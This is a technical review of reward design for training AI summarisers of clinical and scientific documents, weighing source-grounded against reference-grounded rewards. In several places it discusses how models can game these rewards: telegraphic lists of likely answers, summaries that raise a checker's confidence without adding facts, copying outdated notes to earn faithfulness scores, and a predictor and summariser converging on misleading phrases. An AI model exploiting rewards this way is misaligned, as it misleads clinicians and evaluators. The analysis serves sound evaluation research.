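Jeong and colleagues tested the models on 338 new papers. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 checked each claim in the final summaries against the source.

| Training | Question score | Claims supported | Claims contradicted | Supported claims per summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (prompt only) | 31.3 | 98.04% | 0.50% | 33.0 |
| Imitating model-written summaries | 38.8 | 75.01% | 11.62% | 21.0 |
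| MemAgent, an earlier reinforcement-learning method | 52.9 | 98.35% | 0.62% | 47.6 |
| Question score only | 54.4 | 98.37% | 0.65% | 47.3 |
| Question score + answer term | 51.5 | 98.39% | 0.56% | 49.9 |
| Answer and consistency terms only | 50.3 | 98.13% | 0.78% | 63.4 |
| MaxIM: all three | 66.4 | 97.48% | 1.06% | 54.0 |

MaxIM has a question score 12 points higher than a model trained on the question score alone. With 500 tokens, it also scores slightly higher than the untrained model does with 2,000 (64.3).

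The paper's abstract also claims better factual grounding, but this holds only for its second experiment, on simulated chats, in which the summary tracks a user's goals and preferences. Contradicted claims fell to 4.3% in that experiment, from 7.0% with the final reward alone. On scientific papers, MaxIM has the lowest share of supported claims of all the models trained with reinforcement learning, and repeating the check with Gemini 3.0 Flash gave the same result. Because MaxIM's summaries also contain more claims, the number of contradicted ones rises from about 0.3 to 0.6 per summary. That number is still small, so in practice the summaries give more facts with slightly lower accuracy.

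The consistency term also seems to have worked differently from its stated purpose. On these papers, it probably did more to help the model retain information than to stop it from inventing claims. Adding the term to the other two rewards raised the question score by 15 points, while the share of supported claims fell slightly. GPT-4.1 also rated how well each update preserved earlier content and added new evidence, and this rating rose from 6.0 to 7.6 out of ten.

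The size of the improvement depends on when the extra terms fade out. Keeping them throughout gave 57.1, and fading them earlier or later gave about 61. Jeong and colleagues chose the schedule on a validation set of 44 papers, where the four options scored within 3 points of each other. The published margins of error, about 1.3 to 1.5 points, account for differences between papers but not between training runs. No human rated the summaries.

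### When the answering model already knows

The MaxIM experiments show how easily a model can answer questions without evidence. In the first version of the questions, the answering model chose correctly 67.5% of the time with no summary, when chance would give 25%. Jeong and colleagues rewrote the wrong options to match the right one in length, shuffled the order, and added an option to abstain. When the model had to choose one of the four answers without abstaining, its accuracy without a summary fell to 27.6%.

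But even a poor summary restored most of the advantage. When the model couldn't abstain, it scored between 87.7% and 94.0% with every method and summary length tested. Jeong and colleagues explain that once the summary identifies the topic, the model can use its own knowledge to rule out implausible options. They conclude that the option to abstain is essential.

The score therefore depends heavily on how much evidence the answering model needs before it answers. With MaxIM's summaries, it answered 68.0% of the questions and scored 66.4. With the untrained model's summaries, it answered 31.9% and scored 31.3. Nearly all its answers were correct in both cases, so the score almost equals the share of questions it answered.

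A summary could raise this score a great deal by making the answering model more confident, without adding any facts. With the untrained model's 100-token summaries, the answering model abstained on 92% of questions and scored 7.0, yet it was right 88.3% of the time when forced to choose. If it had committed to those choices under the normal scoring, it would have scored 84.4, far more than MaxIM's best result. Jeong and colleagues didn't report a test for this kind of gaming. The rise from 33 to 54 supported claims suggests that much of MaxIM's gain was real, but the same model answered the questions in training and testing.

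GPT-4.1 also compared the summaries after 20 chunks, with access to the questions. It rated MaxIM's summaries more useful than the untrained model's in 72.9% of comparisons, and MemAgent's more useful than the untrained model's in 80.1%. When comparing the two directly, it chose MaxIM's over MemAgent's 54.8% of the time, a much narrower lead than MaxIM's 13.5 points on the question score.

The gap between reward and usefulness was clearer in the chat experiment. Its final reward was a rating of how accurately the summary described the user, rather than a set of questions. Training on that reward alone raised the rating from 8.3 to 8.8 out of ten, but an assistant that relied on the resulting summaries scored 0.3 points lower on user satisfaction than one with no summary. Jeong and colleagues attribute this to errors and omissions in the middle of the conversation, which a reward at the end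 doesn't measure.

### Untested risks

Other weaknesses follow from the design of these rewards, but the experiments didn't measure them. The most obvious is that the reward doesn't cover facts that no question asks about. Five questions cover very little of a paper, so the summariser has to learn which kinds of fact the question writer tends to choose. MaxIM's instructions call for questions about motivation, methods, findings and limitations. A model trained on these questions will probably keep those topics and drop other details, even ones that matter to a particular reader. In medicine, if the questions were usually about the main diagnosis and treatment, the model would learn to leave out incidental nodules.

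Background knowledge causes a different problem with clinical questions. If a summary mentions a 7 mm nodule but not the follow-up, the answering model may still choose the right answer because it learned in training that doctors often repeat the scan after six to twelve months. The summary would then get credit for including the follow-up, even though the patient's next doctor would have no record of the recommendation.

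A summary could also turn into a list of likely answers. "Heart failure; furosemide; 20 mg; 40 mg; lung nodule; 7 mm; CT; six months" might answer every question in the example, but a doctor couldn't tell which dose is current. Questions from the source or the gold summary don't penalise the extra dose if the answering model picks the right one. There is a hint of this in MaxIM, where Jeong and colleagues describe a drift towards telegraphic text when they train without the question score. However, they attribute the drift to the consistency term, which can reward wording that the critic rates as unlikely without the source.

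### Rewarding a summary for predicting the outcome

*RASPER* (Hadizadeh Moghaddam, Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues, 2026) rewards clinical summaries for helping a second model predict what happens to the patient, instead of using questions. The summariser condenses the discharge notes from earlier hospital visits. The second model combines these summaries with the coded diagnoses, procedures and drugs in the record, and predicts either the chance of readmission or which drugs doctors will prescribe at the next visit.

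Both models are versions of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. The summariser first learns to imitate summaries by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, while the predictor trains for 20 rounds on its own. PPO then trains the summariser with the reward

r = (average of the predictor's five lowest losses for this patient before PPO) − (its loss with the new summary)

For readmission, the loss is the negative log of the probability the predictor gave to the actual outcome. Raising that probability from 70% to 80% adds 0.13 to the reward, before the program normalises the rewards within each batch. The reward compares the summary with no other text, so it is neither source-grounded nor reference-grounded.

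The summaries improved the predictions. The measure for readmission was AUROC, the probability that the predictor ranks a randomly chosen readmitted patient above one who wasn't readmitted. On MIMIC-III, it was 0.674 with the raw notes, 0.689 with GPT-5.4 mini's summaries and 0.704 with RASPER's. On the newer MIMIC-IV, the figures were 0.691, 0.708 and 0.725. Hadizadeh Moghaddam and colleagues report only prediction scores, with no check of the summaries against the notes. They warn that the summaries may omit relevant information or contain inaccuracies, and present the system as a tool for prediction research.

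In the discharge example, this reward does little to train the model to get the dose right. The medication task predicts which drugs the patient will receive, not how much of each, so "furosemide 20 mg" and "furosemide 40 mg" could be equally useful for the prediction. Even the drug's name may add nothing, because the predictor already has the coded list of earlier medications. Mentioning a nodule that needs another scan in six months may not change the predicted chance of readmission either, in which case the summariser earns more reward by using the space for something else.

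The reward may even favour false statements. If frail patients tend to return to hospital, describing a patient as frail could improve the prediction even if no doctor wrote it. The predictor also continues to train alongside the summariser, so the two could converge on phrases that help the predictor but mean something else to a clinician. A KL penalty makes this less likely, but better predictions alone wouldn't show whether it had happened.

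## Source-based metrics tested against clinicians' annotations

The value of training on a source-grounded reward depends first on whether its scores agree with expert readers' judgments. Tang, Cohan and Gerstein chose their rewards using ratings that came mostly from crowd workers. Adams and colleagues ran a more demanding test, in which six clinicians checked summaries of hospital stays against all the notes written before discharge.

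A Longformer Encoder-Decoder, an older type of model that processes about 16,000 tokens at once, generated the summaries after training on 82,000 admissions to a New York hospital. The test covered 29 stays by patients with HIV, who often have several other illnesses. The summaries contained 245 sentences in total, and the sources contained 703 notes. The researchers highlighted the conditions, drugs, procedures and actions, such as "discharged to home", in each summary. There were about 27 of these elements per summary, and a clinician categorized each one.

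| Category | Meaning | Share of elements | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | The notes mention the element, but the summary gets a detail wrong, such as a dose, a date or the reason for a drug | 11% | 57% |
| Missing | The notes mention the element, but the summary leaves out something important about it | 3% | 37% |
| Not in Notes | The notes don't mention the element | 4% | not rated |
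| Any error | | 18% | |

One summary mentioned that a patient was walking but not that he used a walker, which counts as Missing. This category excludes anything the summary never mentions, so the study doesn't measure how well any metric detects a diagnosis the summary omits entirely.

### How closely the metrics followed the annotations

Adams and colleagues used each metric to score each sentence against the notes, then correlated the scores with the share of the sentence's elements that contained an error. In the table, 0 means no relationship and 1 would mean that the metric tracked the clinicians' annotations perfectly.

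| Metric | What it measures | Correlation, all errors | By category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Share of words copied from the source | 0.46 | Not in Notes 0.39, Incorrect 0.25, Missing 0.02 |
| BARTScore | How probable a language model finds the sentence, given the source | 0.54 | |
| CTC | Share of words that a classifier judges to be genuine, not swapped in | 0.51 | Best on Not in Notes |
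| BERTScore | Similarity of meaning to the source | 0.48 | |
| Entailment | Whether the source entails the sentence | 0.45 | Best on Incorrect |
| FactScore | Support for the sentence, from a checker trained on scientific claims | 0.44 | |
| Reviser | How little a correction model changes the sentence | 0.32 | |
| Distilled | Prediction of several metrics' average score | 0.56 | |

These correlations are moderate. Even at 0.54, BARTScore accounts for only about 29% of the variation in error rates (0.54 squared). The figures are probably a little too high, because they are for the best version of each metric, chosen on the same 245 sentences.

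The differences between categories follow from how the metrics work. CTC is trained to detect words that another model has inserted, which resemble inventions. Entailment checkers are trained on contradictions, which resemble wrong details. Every metric did poorly on Missing. This is almost unavoidable for an entailment checker, because a note that the patient walked with a walker does entail that he walked.

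The comparison includes no question-answering metrics. Adams explains in the thesis that the question generators and grammatical parsers some metrics need don't work on clinical notes, because the syntax of the notes is too different from that of ordinary prose.

### Shorter inputs and clinical training

The older metrics worked best, on average, with very little of the record. Adams and colleagues tried seven ways of selecting source text for each summary sentence, using 42 versions of the metrics. The average correlation was 0.46 with about one source sentence, chosen for its word overlap with the summary sentence. It fell to 0.09 with as much of the record as each metric could take, and at least one version gave higher scores to worse sentences. The best result, 0.54, came from selecting a whole section of about 13 sentences, so the shortest input wasn't best for every metric.

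Selecting so little text causes errors that are not visible in the average correlation. An outdated laboratory value, like a drug that a later note records as stopped, will match the old note that contains it and appear correct. A metric can make this mistake occasionally and still correlate well, but as a reward it would give full credit for outdated values every time.

Scoring one summary sentence at a time also improved correlation. BERTScore's correlation was 0.46 when it processed each sentence separately and 0.36 when it processed the whole summary and then extracted a score for each sentence. BARTScore showed a similar gap (0.52 against 0.44), though its whole-summary version needed a different model to fit the longer text. Clinical notes change topic often, so neighbouring sentences may add more noise than context.

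Training the metrics on clinical text made them slightly worse. BARTScore, CTC and entailment averaged 0.50 in their general-purpose versions, 0.48 after being adapted to clinical text, and 0.47 when the underlying models had also been pretrained on medical text.

### The role of copying

Coverage, which doesn't take meaning into account, did as well as the entailment checker. The metrics that correlated most strongly with copying also tended to correlate most strongly with the clinicians' annotations. Adams's thesis reports a correlation of 0.78 between FactScore and a measure of how long the copied passages were in another set of clinical summaries.

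Copying predicted accuracy here because this summariser copied heavily from the notes and often invented something when it departed from them. On average, 95% of the words in its summaries came from the notes, and a typical word belonged to a copied passage of 39 words. For clinicians' own summaries, the figures were 88% and 12 words.

This difference probably explains why clinical training seemed to do harm. The adapted metrics had learned from clinicians' summaries, so they relied less on copying, which was a good clue here. Among the quarter of sentences with the most rewording, the two clinical versions did better, with correlations of 0.42 and 0.43, compared with 0.30 for the general-purpose BARTScore. That quarter contains only about 61 sentences, but it is the more relevant test for newer language models, which reword more.

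Copied text can also be wrong. One summary repeated the instruction "Rest - as per assessment" word for word from an earlier note, although the patient was gravely ill by discharge.

Adams and colleagues used the link with copying to build better metrics. Adding coverage to BARTScore, CTC and entailment raised the average correlation to about 0.53, with or without clinical training. They also trained the distilled metric in the table to predict the average score of several metrics that relied less on copying. Adding coverage raised its correlation from 0.564 to 0.573. The best of 255 possible combinations (0.583) combined coverage, BARTScore and the distilled metric. Used as a reward, it would directly encourage the model to copy.

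### A good measure can be an unsafe target

Correlation describes how a metric behaves on existing summaries, while training produces new ones. Suppose a metric is the percentage of words copied from the record, and a model has written five summaries, P to T. During training, it also produces two summaries using new approaches. Summary U copies an early note word for word, although half of the note's statements were out of date by discharge. Summary V combines the notes in new wording and is entirely accurate.

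| Summary | Words copied (the metric) | Claims correct |
|---|---|---|
| P | 70% | 60% |
| Q | 80% | 75% |
| R | 85% | 80% |
| S | 90% | 85% |
| T | 95% | 90% |
| U: copies an old note | 100% | 50% |
| V: correct, in its own words | 60% | 100% |

Across summaries P to T, the metric's correlation with accuracy is 0.99, and it ranks all five correctly. Across all seven summaries, the correlation is −0.37. If the seven form one GRPO group, U, the least accurate, gets the highest advantage (+1.3) and V, the most accurate, gets the lowest (−1.8), so the update makes U more probable and V less probable.

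Averaging the copying score with a perfect accuracy check would only partly solve this. V would then score 80 and U 75, but R, S and T would still score higher than V despite their errors. Real metrics are neither pure copying scores nor perfect accuracy checks, and only training runs can show how far a model will exploit the reward for copying.

*GO FIGURE* (Gabriel, Celikyilmaz and colleagues, 2020) proposed five conditions for a factuality metric. Besides correlating with human judgment, the metric should have sensible upper and lower limits, fall as the number of errors rises, respond to different types of error, and work on different kinds of text.

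They tested the second additional condition by planting up to three errors in gold summaries. On XSum, the score from FEQA, which takes its questions from the summary, fell from 27.9 to 15.8 as they planted more wrong names and other entities. But on 250 model-written summaries, FEQA's correlation with the number of errors was 0.04, and a valid metric would have a clearly negative correlation. BERTScore had the same problem on summaries of dialogues.

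Planted errors were still useful for finding weak metrics, because metrics that failed on them, such as ROUGE-L on XSum, also failed on the model's own summaries. Most metrics that did well on planted errors in XSum were also among the better ones on the model's summaries, but FEQA was not. Because of such exceptions, Gabriel and colleagues still consider human annotations necessary. A model trained on the metric may make errors that differ from both kinds, and none of the five conditions covers them. A more direct test would be to train a model on the metric for a while and then ask clinicians to annotate its new summaries.

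### Language-model checkers in 2025 and 2026

Current language models can read far more of a record than the metrics of 2023 could. In *VeriFact*, Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025) built a checker from Llama 3.1, an open model with 70 billion parameters. The checker splits the summary and the patient's record into short statements, then retrieves the statements from the record that are most relevant to each statement in the summary. Llama then classifies each summary statement as supported, not supported or not addressed by the retrieved statements.

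Twenty-five clinicians spent 1,618 hours labelling 13,290 statements from summaries of 100 patients' stays, with three clinicians per statement. For summaries written by a language model, the checker agreed with the clinicians' majority verdict on 88.8% of single claims and 92.7% of whole sentences. The clinicians agreed with one another on 88.5% of the claims and 84.7% of the sentences.

Chung and colleagues suggest that the checker outperforms the average clinician, but the comparison gives the checker an advantage. A majority verdict is less noisy than one clinician's opinion, so an individual clinician would also agree with the majority more often than with a colleague. The checker's figures are also the best of 72 configurations, chosen using the same data.

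Giving the checker more context improved its agreement with the clinicians. The configuration that did best on single claims agreed with them on 70.9% of those claims with 5 retrieved facts and on 88.8% with 50. Agreement was still rising at 50 facts, but Chung and colleagues lacked the hardware to try more. Changing the order of the facts or how their dates appeared made little consistent difference, which they take as a sign that the model made little use of timing. The checker also treats everything in the record as true, so it could pass an outdated statement copied from an old note.

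Agreement was lower for summaries written by doctors, which contain facts from outside the available notes. The checker matched the majority verdict on about two thirds of the statements in these summaries, and often confused statements that the record fails to support with statements that it doesn't address. When Chung and colleagues merged those two labels, agreement rose to about 79%.

Because most statements are correct, a metric can also agree closely with clinicians overall but detect errors poorly. In *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) report the errors separately. OpenAI's GPT-5 and two clinicians labelled each sentence of 46 summaries written by Llama 3.3. In the table, F1 measures agreement on which sentences contain unsupported content.

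| Summaries of | Sentences | Marked as unsupported by GPT-5 / clinician 1 / clinician 2 | F1, GPT-5 and clinicians | F1, between clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultations | 465 | 22 / 32 / 28 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| Hospital stays | 228 | 14 / 12 / 6 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Chest X-ray findings | 79 | 4 / 3 / 2 | 0.31 | 0.80 |

GPT-5's F1 for supported sentences was 0.97 on all three kinds of document, but that figure is not very informative. On hospital stays, GPT-5 agreed with the first clinician on 214 of the 228 sentences. A checker that passed every sentence would have agreed on 216 and would also have had an F1 of 0.97, yet it would give no training signal as a reward.

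On consultations, GPT-5 found only about half of the sentences the clinicians marked as unsupported. On hospital stays, it agreed with the clinicians about as well as they agreed with each other, which is a low standard. All these F1 scores are imprecise because there were so few errors.

Bedi and colleagues compared newer and older types of checker on the same summaries, though their results can't be compared directly with the correlations from 2023 because the annotation methods differ. They set each checker's threshold so that the chance of missing any unsupported sentence in a document would be at most about 15%, then measured the share of sentences it had to flag. For hospital stays, GPT-5-mini flagged 13.5%, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 14.5%, an entailment classifier 61% and AlignScore 59%.

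GPT-5 provided the correct answers for this test, which could favour GPT-5-mini, but Gemini did almost as well, so larger language models do seem much better than the older metrics at picking out unsupported sentences. Qwen3.5-4B, a small model that would be cheaper to run during training, didn't share this advantage and had to flag every sentence. Related models can also miss the same errors. GPT-5 passed 19 sentences in the consultation summaries that a clinician marked as unsupported, and GPT-5-mini gave 7 of them a perfect score.

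Agreement on omissions was higher, with an F1 of 0.80 on hospital stays (0.85 between the clinicians) and 0.66 on consultations (0.72 between the clinicians). Unlike the Missing category of 2023, these omissions include important facts that the summary never mentions. But GPT-5 used the gold summary as a guide to which facts were important, so the result doesn't show that a checker with only the source could do as well. Fox and colleagues also found that language-model judges are poor at noticing absent facts.

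## Both objectives trained on hospital, chemistry and biomedical documents

Adams, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) come closest to comparing the two objectives directly, in *What are the Desired Characteristics of Calibration Sets?* They tuned copies of one summariser either towards agreement with the gold summary, which they call relevance, or towards faithfulness to the source, and repeated the experiment on three collections of documents. Griffin Adams also led the work on revising hospital references and the test of metrics against clinicians' annotations.

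| | Hospital | Chemistry | Biomedical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Notes from one stay | Paper without its abstract | Paper without its abstract |
| Gold summary | Brief hospital course | Authors' abstract | Authors' abstract |
| Training examples | 41,705 | 115,956 | 119,924 |
| Source length in tokens | 8,175 | 5,364 | 3,092 |
| Gold summary length in tokens | 416 | 216 | 205 |
| Gold summary words copied from source | 66% | 90% | 88% |
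| Gold summary's FactScore | 0.52 | 0.76 | 0.74 |

Here, FactScore is the checker's average probability that the source supports a sentence. The score for hospital stays is low partly because MIMIC-III's notes have gaps, whereas abstracts match their papers much more closely.

The models could read only 4,096 tokens, half of an average hospital record and about three quarters of an average chemistry paper. They could not learn a gold-summary fact from the unread part, any more than they could learn one from a missing ward note. For hospital stays, they could also write at most 256 tokens, far fewer than the average gold summary.

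### Ranking for relevance, contrast for faithfulness

Adams and colleagues first trained two long-document models, PRIMERA and LongT5, to imitate the gold summaries. PRIMERA did better overall, so they used it for all the tuning that followed. The tuning loss has two parts:

loss = λ₁ · (next-word prediction of the gold summary) + λ₂ · (calibration loss)

For relevance, the calibration loss teaches the model to rank its own outputs:

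1. PRIMERA and LongT5 each write ten varied summaries of a source.
2. A program scores all 20 against the gold summary with BERTScore and two versions of ROUGE, which count shared words and shared two-word sequences.
3. It selects four of them and ranks them from best to worst.
4. Training adjusts PRIMERA until its own probabilities follow that ranking.

If summary i ranks above summary j, the loss for the pair is

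max( 0, f(j) − f(i) + 0.001 · (j − i) )

where f is the log-probability that PRIMERA gives to a summary, adjusted for length. The loss reaches zero once the better summary is more probable by a small margin, and the margin grows with the distance between the two ranks.

For faithfulness, the program contrasts good summaries with corrupted ones. The good ones are the gold summary and five paraphrases of it by GPT-3, which had example paraphrases from experts in its prompt. The 60 corrupted ones are also versions of the gold summary. In some, a language model has filled in blanked-out noun phrases. In others, a program has swapped names and numbers for different ones from the same source or from elsewhere in the collection. Each training example uses two good summaries, a and b, and two corrupted ones, c and d. The loss for a is

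−log [ exp(sim(a, b)/τ) / ( exp(sim(a, c)/τ) + exp(sim(a, d)/τ) ) ]

Here sim measures how similar the model's internal representations of two summaries are, and τ is a constant. The loss falls as the representations of good summaries become more like each other and less like those of corrupted ones. Unlike the ranking loss, it doesn't act directly on the probability the model assigns to each summary.

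This is contrastive calibration rather than reinforcement learning, because the candidates exist before tuning begins and the model never receives a score for something it has just written. In his thesis, Adams compares the approach to DPO, which he describes as essentially calibration to human preferences.

It is also not a pure comparison of reference-grounded and source-grounded training, because both versions keep imitating the gold summary through the first term of the loss. The "faithful" examples also come from the gold summary, so for hospital stays they contain facts that the notes don't support. When the program picks its four candidates at random, the source-based metrics are used only to decide which saved version of the model to keep.

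Later methods built preference pairs without the gold summary. Ye and colleagues used source-based metrics to rank pairs of the model's own summaries. *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (2026) uses a hallucination detector to guide the model in revising its first attempt at a patient's discharge instructions. DPO then trains the model to prefer the revision over the first attempt.

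### Gains in each domain

Adams and colleagues measured relevance with the same scores they used for ranking. For faithfulness they combined FactScore, BARTScore and BERTScore, all computed against the source. They report each change as a multiple of the score's standard deviation before tuning. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a gain of 0.22 moves a typical summary from the 50th percentile of the old scores to about the 59th.

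The table gives the change in relevance, then in faithfulness. Adams and colleagues tried 14 methods of choosing the four candidates for relevance and 9 methods for faithfulness.

| Tuned towards | Hospital | Chemistry | Biomedical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold summary, random choice | +0.220 / +0.180 | +0.081 / −0.038 | +0.028 / +0.061 |
| Gold summary, average of 14 | +0.211 / +0.104 | +0.044 / −0.040 | +0.027 / +0.001 |
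| Faithfulness, random choice | −0.264 / +0.133 | −0.054 / +0.085 | +0.005 / +0.165 |
| Faithfulness, average of 9 | −0.094 / +0.237 | −0.085 / +0.072 | −0.023 / +0.089 |

The tables give no margins of error, so changes of a few hundredths mean little. Both objectives changed scores most on the hospital documents. Adams and colleagues conclude that calibration helps most when the references are noisy, possibly because training on the model's own outputs dilutes the noise.

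Length is another likely reason. Before tuning, PRIMERA's summaries of hospital stays averaged 119 tokens, compared with 416 for the gold summaries, so it could gain relevance by writing more. Choosing the longest candidates raised hospital relevance by 0.255, and choosing the shortest raised it by 0.181. On biomedical papers, where the model's summaries were already slightly longer than the gold ones, the shortest candidates worked better.

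When examples were chosen at random, relevance tuning towards the noisy hospital references improved measured faithfulness more than faithfulness tuning did (0.180 against 0.133). One apparent reason is that the relevance candidates are summaries a model wrote from the notes, while the "faithful" examples are the gold summary and its paraphrases. Relevance tuning also lengthened the copied passages, and longer copied passages tend to score higher on these metrics. But copying can't fully explain the gain, because the copied passages grew even more in chemistry, where the faithfulness score fell.

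The hospital faithfulness scores are also less trustworthy than the others. FactScore, one of the three components, averaged 0.52 both on the gold summaries and on versions in which a program had swapped every name and number it could find, so it couldn't distinguish the good examples from the corrupted ones. In chemistry, the same corruption lowered FactScore from 0.76 to 0.65.

Tuning towards the gold summary did little to improve faithfulness on papers, and the score fell with 9 of 14 strategies in chemistry and 8 of 14 in biomedicine. One possible reason is that the models' abstracts already scored higher on FactScore than the authors' own (0.83 to 0.85 against 0.76 in chemistry), so there was little to gain from making them more like the authors'.

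### Whether faithfulness costs relevance

Adams and colleagues conclude that improving faithfulness lowers relevance on average, though they call the trend inconclusive. Across nine strategies and three domains, faithfulness tuning raised the faithfulness score in all 27 cases and lowered relevance in 19.

The published figures don't consistently show the largest losses in relevance for the strategies with the largest gains in faithfulness, as they should if the model were trading one for the other. Across the nine strategies, the correlation between the change in faithfulness and the change in relevance works out at +0.13 for hospital stays, −0.53 for chemistry and +0.84 for biomedical papers. Only chemistry fits a trade-off, and removing a single strategy changes its correlation to about +0.08. Nine points are too few to establish any of these relationships, but they give little reason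 to think that each gain in faithfulness brings a fixed loss in relevance.

The Hard strategy picks the corrupted summaries to which the model assigns the highest probability and the good ones to which it assigns the lowest. It raised average faithfulness by 0.179, the largest gain of any strategy, compared with 0.083 for the opposite choice. The model therefore seems to learn more from the contrast when it would otherwise have favoured the error. In chemistry, Hard raised faithfulness by 0.215 and lowered relevance by 0.233, the largest change in each direction.

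Some of the lost relevance may come from how the examples were made. Corrupting a gold summary leaves most of its words in place, while paraphrasing changes many of them. In chemistry, the paraphrases had a BERTScore of 0.94 against the gold summary, and the corrupted versions scored between 0.95 and 0.99. Training on this contrast therefore pushes the model towards texts that overlap less with the gold summary, and relevance scores can fall even if the summary keeps all the important content. Adams and colleagues suggest putting more errors into the less relevant examples, so that both objectives favour the same examples.

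They tested a version of this idea with relevance tuning by choosing sets of four candidates whose relevance and faithfulness rankings agreed as closely as possible. The average gains over the untuned model were 0.049 in relevance and 0.151 in faithfulness. The relevance gain is about half the average for the other strategies (0.094). The mean of the two gains is 0.100, barely better than the 0.096 from choosing the shortest candidates.

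### What the chemists found

Automatic relevance scores measure only agreement with one reference abstract, so Adams and colleagues also asked four chemists, all co-authors of the study, to judge the summaries. The chemists read each paper, marked the errors in three generated abstracts and ranked the abstracts by how well they captured the paper's key points. The main text lists 25 papers and 75 abstracts, but an appendix gives 50 papers. The relevance-tuned model used the random selection strategy, and the faithfulness-tuned model used the Hard strategy.

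| Model | Errors that conflict with the paper | Unsupported additions | Total errors | Average rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 2.00 | 1.24 | 3.24 | 2.04 |
| Tuned for relevance | 1.67 | 1.43 | 3.10 | 1.85 |
| Tuned for faithfulness | 1.10 | 0.81 | 1.90 | 2.12 |

Faithfulness tuning reduced errors by 41%. Relevance tuning hardly changed the total, but its abstracts contained the most unsupported additions. Adams and colleagues suggest that the model was imitating authors, who bring outside knowledge into their abstracts. A reference-grounded reward would be expected to encourage this kind of guessing, although the difference from the untuned model is small.

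The ranks are weak evidence of a trade-off between faithfulness and relevance, though Adams and colleagues take them as confirmation of one. The faithfulness-tuned model's average rank was 0.08 worse than the untuned model's, or about two places in total across 25 papers. If the chemists had ranked the abstracts at random, the gap between two models' average ranks would have a standard deviation of about 0.28, so even the largest gap in the table, 0.27, could easily be chance. The chemists were also judging the case in which a trade-off should have been easiest to see, because Hard caused the greatest loss of automatically measured relevance in chemistry.

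The reduction in errors is also less clear than it looks, because the table counts errors per abstract, not per statement. The faithfulness score correlated at −0.75 with summary length. In the one example Adams and colleagues print in full, the faithfulness-tuned abstract is about half as long as the relevance-tuned one. The chemist ranked the shorter abstract last because it included so little about the paper's contribution. Counting errors per statement would have shown how much of the improvement came from accuracy and how much from brevity.

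No clinician judged the hospital summaries. They had the largest measured loss of relevance (0.326, under one strategy), but part of that loss could have come from removing facts that the notes never supported.

### Quantities, units and unfamiliar compounds

A technical abstract draws closely on its paper, so agreement with the abstract and support from the paper overlap more than they do in hospital records. The remaining errors are often small and specific. Suppose a paper lists the yields of a dozen reactions that differ only in the catalyst. A summary that attributes the highest yield to the wrong catalyst may use only words and numbers from the paper, so a word-overlap score will hardly change. In all three models' abstracts, the chemists found more of these conflicts with the paper than unsupported additions.

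The printed example is about how certain enzymes distinguish ATP from GTP, two similar molecules that carry energy in cells. Both the untuned and the relevance-tuned model confused the two several times. The relevance-tuned model also misreported a binding constant (a measure of how tightly two molecules bind) and mentioned "guanine tripsheets", which don't exist. The faithfulness-tuned model wrote a shorter abstract, but it also contained errors in abbreviations and measured values. That model had been trained to recognise roughly this kind of error, since the corruptions used in training included swapped entities and numbers.

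The printed abstracts give the binding constant in µM, but the µ appears as a string of character codes. A checker that doesn't recognise these codes could reject a correct value or miss a wrong unit.

Checkers may also have seen less of a field's vocabulary in training. The BARTScore model was trained on biomedical papers, and its average log-probability per token was −6.29 for PRIMERA's chemistry abstracts and −3.77 for its biomedical ones. A typical token in a chemistry abstract therefore got about a twelfth of the probability of one in a biomedical abstract. Adams and colleagues attribute the gap to differences between the two fields. A reward built on such a score could push a model away from a correct but unusual compound name and towards a more familiar word.

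Adams and colleagues removed tables and image captions from the chemistry papers, so the source text lacks some of the evidence for the numbers in the abstracts. If an abstract quotes a yield that appears only in a table, the model can match it only by guessing.

### Training on scientific papers in 2025 and 2026

Recent evidence on technical documents is limited. Apart from Jeong and colleagues' study, which used questions on scientific papers to train a summariser, the closest studies either used no reward or didn't measure factual errors.

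Paraskevopoulou, Passali and Tsoumakas (2026), in *Less is More*, asked whether authors' abstracts are good enough to train on. They cite earlier research that found abstracts that omitted harms, gave inconsistent numbers or drew conclusions stronger than the results justified. They took 10,000 abstracts from a new collection of 1.88 million biomedical papers and scored each against its paper with four metrics. The median AlignScore was 0.626, and the lowest tenth scored below 0.473. Gemini 2.5 Flash, judging consistency, coherence and relevance, gave a higher average score of 0.902.

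Paraskevopoulou and colleagues then used the metrics to select training examples. They report that models trained on high-scoring abstracts did better than models trained on the same number of random ones, and sometimes matched models trained on larger random sets on factuality measures. Human judgments would make the comparison more convincing, because the team used the same family of metrics to score the abstracts and the generated summaries.

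The metrics also differed on which abstracts were good, and the highest correlation between any two was 0.52. SummaC's correlations with the other three were between −0.04 and 0.07, even though the team had given it a biomedical entailment model. Selecting the "best" abstracts with SummaC would therefore produce a very different training set than selecting them with any of the others. Another metric, FineSurE, returned usable output for only 5,775 of the 10,000 abstracts, which would make it hard to use as a reward on papers of this length.

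Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization*, did use reinforcement learning. One of their two tasks was to write a related-work paragraph from the abstracts of a paper and the papers it cites, about four documents on average. A 7-billion-parameter model extracts five topics from each source and five from the summary, and a second program measures how similar the topics are in meaning. The reward uses two averages:

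coverage = average over source topics of [ highest similarity to any summary topic ]

precision = average over summary topics of [ highest similarity to any source topic ]

The topic reward is the harmonic mean of the two, averaged over the sources. A length reward, exp(−|target length − summary length| / target length), discourages summaries that are too long or too short. In early trials, some summaries reached five times the target length. GRPO trains a model with 0.5 billion parameters on the weighted sum of the rewards.

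This reward is source-grounded and, unlike entailment, encourages the model to cover what the sources discuss. Li and colleagues report better results than their baselines, and further improvement when they added ROUGE against the gold summary. But they measured word overlap, similarity of meaning and matching topics, and did not separately check for factual errors. "The catalyst raised the yield" and "the catalyst lowered the yield" have the same topics, so the reward could give both sentences the maximum score.

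## Copying the source to earn a faithfulness reward

The easiest way to write a faithful summary is to copy sentences from the source, and a model can learn to do this even when the reward comes from people. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained OpenAI's GPT-2 to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. Labellers chose the best of four summaries, a second model learned to predict their choices, and its predictions served as the reward. After training on 60,000 labels, the summariser copied whole sentences 98% of the time on news and 71% on Reddit.

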